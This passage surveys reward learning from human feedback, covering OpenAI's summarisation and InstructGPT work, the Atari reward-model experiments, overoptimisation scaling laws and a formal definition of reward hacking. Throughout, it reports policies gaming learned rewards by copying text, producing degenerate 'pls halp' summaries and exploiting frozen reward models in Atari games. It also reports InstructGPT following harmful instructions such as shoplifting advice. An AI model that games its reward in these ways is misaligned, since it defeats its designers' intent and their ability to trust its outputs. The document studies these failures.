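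OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes the copying to the raters' instructions, which told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. This explanation has some support, because a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, the copying policy was accurate in 26 on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries.

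But raters may also have been taking a shortcut. Checking that a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than judging whether a paraphrase is faithful, so a rater who mainly looks for copying can work fast. The second project helps separate the two explanations. On news, Stiennon and colleagues re-examined their own raters' preference for the first three sentences and found it reasonable, since many references left out a key point or added facts not in the article. On Reddit, however, their more carefully trained raters gave copied opening sentences poor marks, while the 2019 raters had chosen them over the reference 97 percent of the time. Some of that difference may come from better references, because the second project filtered out very short ones. One reference in the 2019 data reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A shortcut still seems likely to explain much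 of the difference.

The raters who approved the fake grasp in 2017 could not see the depth of the scene, whereas the summarisation raters had the whole post and lacked only the time or inclination to check it. The KL penalty did little to prevent copying, because GPT-2 already copied some of the time and the policy only had to do it more often.

### The reversed sign

One training run failed for a reason that had nothing to do with the raters. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce whatever the reward model scored lowest. This would usually lead to gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The run in effect maximised

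$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)},$$

which favours text that is fluent and as bad as possible. The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, even cheerful ones. The policy quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, so that any rater could stop a run.

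The episode shows that a designer's mistake can still determine the objective when the reward is learned. The raters had followed their instructions, and the reward model had learned what they disliked. A more accurate reward model would probably have made the output worse, because it would have identified the disliked text more precisely. The designers did not have to define cheerfulness, but they still chose the sign of the reward, the value of $\beta$ and the wording of the instructions. They also kept a handwritten rule that gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. An error in any of these would change what the policy learns, as an error in a written reward function would.

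### Selecting and checking the raters

Ziegler and colleagues thought data quality was the main limit on their summaries. When two researchers each picked the best of four responses, they agreed about 60 percent of the time. A researcher and a rater agreed only about 40 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random picking. Judgements also went straight into training, so the reward model might already have learned from a careless rater's answers before anyone identified the problem.

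Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model between batches. They recruited raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Before reading the original post, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Between 10 and 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a common pool so that the team could compare raters.

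Raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time on a set of pairs that both had judged, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. With two options, random choices would agree 50 percent of the time. Over the whole training set, two raters agreed on 72 percent of pairs. A majority of three raters matched the researchers more often than a single rater did, but the team usually collected one judgement per pair so that it could label more pairs.

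These checks measure how well raters reproduce the researchers' idea of a good summary, which is how Stiennon and colleagues defined the task. Their written guidance told raters to consider, in rough order of importance, whether a summary captured the essence of the post, was clear, was accurate, served the same purpose, was short and kept the style. The researchers now specified the task through how they hired raters and a page of written guidance. For tasks where people disagree about what is good, they write that researchers' own judgements are probably not the right standard and that affected groups should help to set it.

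### Better than the authors' own summaries

The final reward models learned from 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The policy started from a model already trained to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users attach to their posts. Raters preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on feedback to the users' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still. It had learned to write longer summaries, which raters tended to like, but after a correction for length they still preferred its summaries to the users' own about 65 percent of the time.

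The summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts are not a high standard for comparison. One of the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) describes such references as usually noisy. The final evaluation also relied on the team's own raters, whose preferences had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous", because it can't show that the raters' preferences are the right ones. The team also could not afford to test whether raters would have helped as much by writing good summaries for the model to imitate, though OpenAI's book project a year later found an advantage for comparisons.

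### ROUGE and the reward model under pressure

The reward model replaced ROUGE, a hand-designed metric that counts the words and short word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. A faithful summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score, while a summary that swaps two people's names scores almost as well as a correct one. By contrast, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original summary higher than a version with the roles reversed about 97 percent of the time.

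Stiennon and colleagues measured how often each method picked the same summary as a rater. The table gives the percentages and, for comparison, how often another rater picked the same summary.

| Summaries compared | Another rater | Reward model, 6.7 billion | ROUGE | Picking the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, smaller imitation model | 68.6 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 54.4 |
| Reddit, larger imitation model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
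| Reddit, policy trained on feedback | 60.4 | 62.3 | 49.9 | 55.8 |
| News, imitation model | 66.9 | 66.5 | 55.2 | 62.4 |

The reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did, even on news articles, which were not in its training data. ROUGE predicted raters' choices little better than summary length did on Reddit posts, and worse than length on news. On the best summaries, ROUGE did no better than chance, so it was least useful for improving them further.

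The team also used each measure to choose summaries, sampling up to 2,048 candidates from an imitation model and keeping the one with the highest score. Choosing by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than choosing by the reward model, and at a much lower level of quality.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, lowering $\beta$ to let some of them move further from the starting model. Raters liked the summaries more at first. With further optimisation, the reward model predicted continued improvement but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. Later experiments measured this kind of overoptimisation systematically.

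The main policies ended with KL divergences of 14 and 18 from the starting model, and the worst published examples come from a policy that reached 250. Over a 48-token summary, a divergence of 18 means that each token is typically about 1.5 times as likely as under the starting model, and 250 means about 180 times. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the overoptimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continued in the same style. The other examples repeat the same stock phrases, and most end with a plea such as "pls halp".

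Another of the team's tests suggests where the pleas came from. They took summaries of embarrassing stories, whose writers were not asking for advice, and added the question "What should I do?" The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one only a quarter of the time. About two thirds of the training posts concerned relationships, and people who write such posts often want advice. A closing request for help was probably correlated with good summaries in the comparisons, and the policy learned to add one to almost every summary.

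## InstructGPT: a learned reward for general instructions, 2022

OpenAI had trained separate reward models for two narrow tasks, continuing stories and summarising posts. Its next project used a single reward model for almost anything a customer might type. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 on human judgements and called the results InstructGPT. In January 2022 the company made InstructGPT models the default in its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its language models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. The deployed models used the same human feedback as the paper's models but a slightly different training method.

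### Predicting the web and following instructions

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token of text, most of it from the internet. A model that does this well continues a prompt with text likely to follow it on the web, which may not be what the user wants. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a definition of the word "serendipity" and an instruction to use it in a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 responded with three more definitions, each followed by a request to use the word in a sentence. That is a reasonable prediction, since a web page with one vocabulary exercise usually has several. Given a French prompt requesting a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments.

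Ouyang and colleagues call the next-token objective "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following the user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI had a practical reason to use this proxy, since the web supplies training text that nobody has to label. The company had relied on the CoastRunners score for a similar reason, because the game already provided it.

Users could partly work around the problem by writing a request as text whose natural continuation was the answer, for example by placing a few solved examples before it. To give GPT-3 a fair chance in their tests, two of the researchers competed to find the best opening text, each spending an hour looking for the one that gave GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. InstructGPT was meant to fix the specification once, in training, so that users would not have to fix it in the prompt for each task.

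### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Training had three stages, each with its own set of prompts.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by raters | Written by customers | What raters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A good response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
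| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In the first stage, raters wrote the response they thought the user wanted, and the team used supervised learning to train GPT-3 to imitate these responses. Raters also had to write most of the prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to a model that did not follow them. Training for more than one pass through the demonstrations improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, even though the models began to get worse at predicting new demonstrations after the first pass, which is usually a signal to stop. The team therefore made sixteen passes and used the reward model to choose which version to keep.

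In the second stage, raters ranked several responses to the same prompt. The best of nine responses beats eight others, the second best beats seven, and so on, so one ranking yields

$$\binom{9}{2} = \frac{9 \times 8}{2} = 36$$

comparisons. Ranking four responses yields six. Over the whole training set this comes to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the removal of ties, whereas the summarisation project had about 65,000.

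The loss is the one from earlier work, averaged over all the pairs in a ranking:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses the rater ranked, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater placed higher in a pair, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula from the 2017 work. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

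Ranking nine responses to a prompt produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model was updated on the same response repeatedly and overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting. It also reduced computation, because the reward model had to process each response only once.

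As in 2017, comparisons did not determine the reward's zero point, so the team set it so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rated a response above the average demonstration. The team used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of all three sizes, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable and would have required far more computing.

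In the third stage, the policy generated 256,000 responses to customers' prompts and the reward model scored each one. The usual KL penalty applied, measured here from a model trained on the demonstrations. The team could have repeated the second and third stages indefinitely, ranking the newest policy's responses each time, but most of the comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations. The reward model was therefore trained on relatively little of the kind of text it had to score late in training. A more extreme version of this mismatch had caused the *Pong* agent's endless rallies.

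### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning made the models worse at several standard tests of language ability. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid any method with a high one. To offset it, they added a term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big].$$

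The first part is the reward with its KL penalty, where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model trained on demonstrations and $\beta$ is 0.02. The second part is larger when the policy gives a higher probability to ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, so the policy still trains on next-token prediction while it learns to get a higher reward. The weight $\gamma$ was 27.8, and the policy trained on eight passages of ordinary text for each response it wrote.

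The table shows the effect on the 175-billion-parameter model when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or comparing) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
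| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The added term recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, and the model outscored GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It did little for DROP, where training on demonstrations alone had already caused most of the decline. When the prompt did include worked examples, the final model came within two points of GPT-3 on DROP.

Increasing the KL penalty did not restore benchmark performance as well as mixing in pretraining data did. When the team raised $\beta$ to a hundred times its usual value on the smallest model, scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The final objective therefore includes some of the next-word prediction objective that the paper calls misaligned, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that the added term may bring back bad behaviour found in web text.

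Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. OpenAI suggests that the fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

### What improved and what did not

Raters preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For this kind of request, a better objective improved responses more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Raters chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over the same-sized GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given a good opening text. The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had not used in training. Many of these customers had written their prompts for an early InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts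 written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. The researchers point out that academic tasks tend to be ones a program can mark, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. The learned reward was most useful here for open-ended tasks, which a program can't easily mark.

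On tasks where the response should use only the text in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT added information that was not in the prompt 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

The evidence on truthfulness in general is less clear. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section describes the improvement, as judged by people, as "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The gain was much bigger when models trained to mark the answers were used instead, with the share of true and informative answers at the largest size rising from 25 to 69 percent. Two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out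 that the automatic metrics overstated the gains, according to the paper's acknowledgements. This is a small case of a learned judge overrating the outputs of a newly trained model.

Results on toxic language depended on the instructions the models were given. The team gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them already offensive, and an automatic classifier scored how toxic the continuations were. The table shows the average scores for the largest models, with higher scores meaning more toxic text.

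| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. Without that request it was no better than GPT-3, and human raters found the same. When asked to be offensive, it was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. Training had made the model follow both kinds of instruction more closely, and Ouyang and colleagues say that following harmful instructions is perhaps its greatest limitation.

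InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3 in tests of bias. The tests used pairs of sentences, such as one in which a mechanic tells a customer that "he" had completed the repair and the same sentence with "she". An unbiased model should find both equally likely, which would give an entropy of 1 bit, and a lower score counts as more biased. On this set the largest GPT-3 scored 0.735 and the largest InstructGPT 0.737. With the respectful instruction, GPT-3 scored 0.796 and InstructGPT 0.696. The measure is crude, and Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern. They thought the instructed models had become more certain of their choices, whether or not these were stereotypes.

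A more encouraging result was that the training carried over to requests the raters had hardly covered. About 96 percent of the data was in English, but InstructGPT wrote a story in French about a frog and answered questions about computer code. It sometimes answered in English when the instruction was in another language. The team selected these examples and did not measure how often the model succeeded. Still, nobody could write a reward function for following instructions in general, and training with a learned one seems to have generalized beyond the cases in its data.

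### Instructions for readers who already understand them

The designers had now written much of the specification as instructions for people. Under the published instructions, which come from the final evaluation, raters judge whether a response is helpful, truthful and harmless. The instructions explain each word with examples. A helpful response answers the question the user meant, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. A truthful response corrects a false premise in the question. Harmlessness covers damage to people, property, the environment and institutions.

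Under the instructions, raters should usually rank the more truthful and harmless response higher when the three aims conflict. They may prefer the more helpful one if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loans. In doubtful cases, they should ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

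Like the 2017 guidance for contractors, this rule relies on readers already knowing roughly what its words mean, in this case "much", "slightly" and "high-stakes". The designers still had to decide what to ask for, and a poor decision could affect the policy.

InstructGPT tended to hedge even when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed some possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues note that the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that the hedging comes partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward responses that admit uncertainty. Raters may have favoured hedged answers in general, in which case the reward model would have learned that preference and trained the policy to hedge too often. The instruction was sensible,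 but like many handwritten rewards, it went wrong when training applied it to cases its writers had not considered.

Another answer accepted the premise that one should eat socks after meditating and offered several theories as to why. Under the final instructions, this would count as a failure. The researchers attributed it to a shortage of questions with false premises in the training prompts.

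### Helpfulness first in training, last in evaluation

The team told raters producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it reversed the order, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those its designers held.

When asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical advice. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which raters had prioritized helpfulness as instructed.

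Ouyang and colleagues did not put harmlessness first because they would have had to teach the model to refuse some requests, and whether a request is harmful often depends on what the user will do with the answer. For example, someone may want toxic text to train a filter that detects it. Models might also learn to refuse innocent requests. Earlier in the project, raters had judged whether responses were "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because it required too much guessing about later use. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violence or insulted a protected group.

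The order probably made little difference for most requests. Raters labelled about 7 percent of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, and an ordinary request, such as one for a shopping list, involves no trade-off between safety and helpfulness. This objection therefore does little to weaken the figures for overall preference. The choice matters for the rare requests where the aims conflict, which are the ones a safety researcher would worry about.

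### Forty contractors and the people who chose them

About 40 contractors hired through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI did the work. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 percent had a university degree.

The researchers chose the raters with a test. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, ranked responses and wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers compared the results with their own judgements. The pass marks were roughly 75 percent agreement and an average of 6 out of 7 for the replies. Candidates also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech, because the law did not allow the company to hire by demographic group. A candidate with consistent but different views of what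 made a good response would probably have failed. Hiring therefore introduced the researchers' own preferences into the reward model, as it had in the summarisation project. The researchers also influenced the model by answering raters' questions in a shared chat room.

Even after this selection, two raters agreed on a pair of responses only 73 percent of the time. Most comparisons went to only one contractor, to save money, so the data rarely showed where another might have disagreed.

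To check whether the models had learned only the original raters' preferences, the team hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The team also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6 percent of the time. Both results show that the reward model did not depend on a few individuals. But the second group came from the same two companies as the first, so neither test covers the wider public, and OpenAI says more work is needed on broader groups of users.

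Customers also shaped the objective, since their prompts determined which situations the reward model learned about. The team took the prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, and used no more than about 200 from any one user. For most of the project, only people from a waiting list could get access, and OpenAI's employees had supplied the initial names on it. The raters had to infer what a prompt's writer wanted from the prompt alone, without knowing what the response was for. A company might want something that harms its users, such as a chatbot that keeps them online for as long as possible.

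Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligns GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". They don't claim that this group, or OpenAI's customers, are the right people to ask. They think it impossible to train one system that suits everyone, and suggest models that different groups could adjust to their own values, though such a model might still affect people outside the group. DeepMind's 2018 agenda had set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. For InstructGPT, OpenAI answered it in practice through a hiring test, a waiting list and a document of instructions.

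### ChatGPT

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that brought the method to the general public. According to the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022), it was trained the same way as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how people supplied the data. For the demonstrations, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. For the reward model, trainers talked with the chatbot, and the team picked one of its messages at random, generated alternatives and had trainers rank them. OpenAI ran this process several times, starting from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series.

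In the announcement, OpenAI attributed some of ChatGPT's faults to the feedback. Trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, so the chatbot was often wordy. It also sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to correct them.

Users soon complained that some of ChatGPT's answers were politically biased. OpenAI replied in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that the people who rated the answers worked from written guidelines. Some guidelines were specific, such as an instruction not to complete requests for illegal content, and others were broad, such as avoiding a position on controversial topics. OpenAI met the raters every week to answer questions and clarify the guidelines. It could not foresee everything users would type, so it wrote guidance for a few categories and relied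 on the model to generalise from the ratings. It published part of the guidelines and said that any bias that emerged despite them was a bug.

That reply treats the guidelines as the specification and the model's behaviour as an attempt to meet it. OpenAI later wrote a much fuller document, the Model Spec. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* described its first version, from 2024, as high-level guidelines for human labellers. A 2025 edition says that OpenAI trains its models to follow the document, but that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

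## Training too hard against a learned reward: Atari in 2018, language models in 2022

A reward model is most reliable on the kind of behaviour that people have already judged, and training moves the policy away from that behaviour. One team studied the effects of this on Atari games in 2018, and another studied them on language models in 2022. Both teams mostly replaced the human raters with a program, so they could compare the learned reward with the true one at any point in training.

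### A frozen reward model on nine games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the 2017 method to nine games. The team, from DeepMind and OpenAI, added demonstrations because an agent that starts by moving at random may never do anything worth comparing. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent learned to imitate this play, then trained against a reward model fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program compared the clips by choosing the one with more game points. The longest schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the main training began.

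Agents trained this way beat pure imitation on at least seven of the nine games and outplayed people on *Pong* and *Enduro*. On *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress.

Human raters did clearly worse than the program on three games, partly because they tried to teach something other than the score. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they marked down deaths, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart.

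The team then took the reward model from the best run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Having a complete reward model from the first step should have made learning easier, but the new agent did not do significantly better on any game, and it did much worse on *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In these three games the agent found loopholes in the reward model, and the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

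Rater error can't explain this, because the program that reads the score supplied the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that timing was part of the problem. The learned reward matched the true reward closely across 1,000 steps but only roughly across 25. A reward model that gives credit for a treasure slightly too early will still rank most clips correctly, but an agent could collect that credit repeatedly without ever taking the treasure.

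The team also saw the score drop while the predicted reward rose during ordinary training, when feedback continued. These episodes were temporary because once an exploit became common, it soon appeared in the comparisons, and the updated reward model stopped rewarding it. A frozen reward model has been corrected only for the loopholes that an earlier agent happened to find, and nobody corrects it when a new agent finds another. The *Pong* rallies of 2017 came from a reward model trained only on early, clumsy play. The 2018 models came from complete, successful runs, so their failure is stronger evidence that a good reward model can't simply be reused.

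Continuous feedback requires people to keep labelling throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues put the rate at 750 comparisons an hour, so 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. In the experiments with real raters, someone had to label new clips about every six hours. A full run of 50 million steps lasts about ten days, so it needs around 40 labelling sessions. The comparisons covered less than 1 percent of the agent's experience, and the next agent would need its own comparisons. Comparing two long written answers takes much longer than comparing two short clips.

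### A gold standard in place of people

OpenAI's summarisation team had already seen raters' opinion of the summaries fall while the reward model's score rose. They had only a few measurements, because each one required paid human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured the gold score as optimisation proceeded.

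They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy's parameters alone, but the selected responses still differ from typical ones. Their KL divergence from the original policy is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence, $d$, as their measure of distance from the starting policy. They set the starting policy's gold score to zero and found that two simple formulas fitted the results:

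$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

In the best-of-$n$ formula, $a$ is how steeply the gold score rises at first, and $b$ determines how soon the gains run out. The table uses the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$.

| Distance $d$ | Number of responses to choose from | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 148 | 1 |
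| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$. In this example, the response the proxy scores highest out of 24 million is on average no better than one picked at random.

Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-$n$ does for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score.

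Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimization and similar methods. Using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, it found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

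### Why the gold score falls

A noisy proxy would be disappointing without being harmful. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, that both follow a bell curve, and that both average zero. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score $p$ is then

$$p \times \frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score, half of every gain on the proxy is a gain in the gold score. With noise of this kind, more optimisation would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy, and the noise can't make the gold score fall.

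Gao and colleagues mainly blame extrapolation for the fall. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy rated "A sponge" the best of 10 responses and a muddled sentence about tornadoes the best of 100. It scored the tornado sentence nearly four times as high as "A sponge", while the gold model gave the tornado sentence a negative score. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

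### Larger proxies, more data and a fallible gold model

Larger proxies can be optimised further before the gold score starts to fall. For reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same at every proxy size, while $b$ shrank steadily as the proxy grew. For best-of-$n$, both changed smoothly with size. In the illustrative example, lowering $b$ from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the peak gold score from 1, reached with the best of 148 responses, to 1.25, reached with the best of about 1,400.

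More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones did.

The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the team had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher level. The team tried only these two sizes.

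Most laboratories relied on a KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It only kept the policy from moving as far, which had the same effect as ending training early. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and it made a clear mistake on the question about holes. Of 30,000 responses, the one that the proxy scored highest described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored this above "A sponge", so the experiment counts it as an improvement, though few people would agree. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation and give the example of the robot that only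 seemed to grasp an object. The gold model and the proxies also share a design and may make the same mistakes. None of the policies could deliberately manipulate its proxy, and the team warns that the formulas may fail for systems that can.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Better proxies postpone the decline, which raises the question of whether some imperfect proxy could rule it out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a mathematical answer. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. With $J_1(\pi)$ for the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the same under the true reward, the condition is

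$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, improving the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if, for each room, the robot either always cleans it or never does. The kitchen can then change the gap between two choices by at most 1 point, which can turn a ranking into a tie but can't reverse it.

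This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. For example, one robot might clean only the attic, on half of all days chosen at random, while another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy gives the first robot 0.5 points a day and the second 0, but the owner values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region where a policy can change slightly in any direction and stay inside. The set of all policies that may act at random is one example. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

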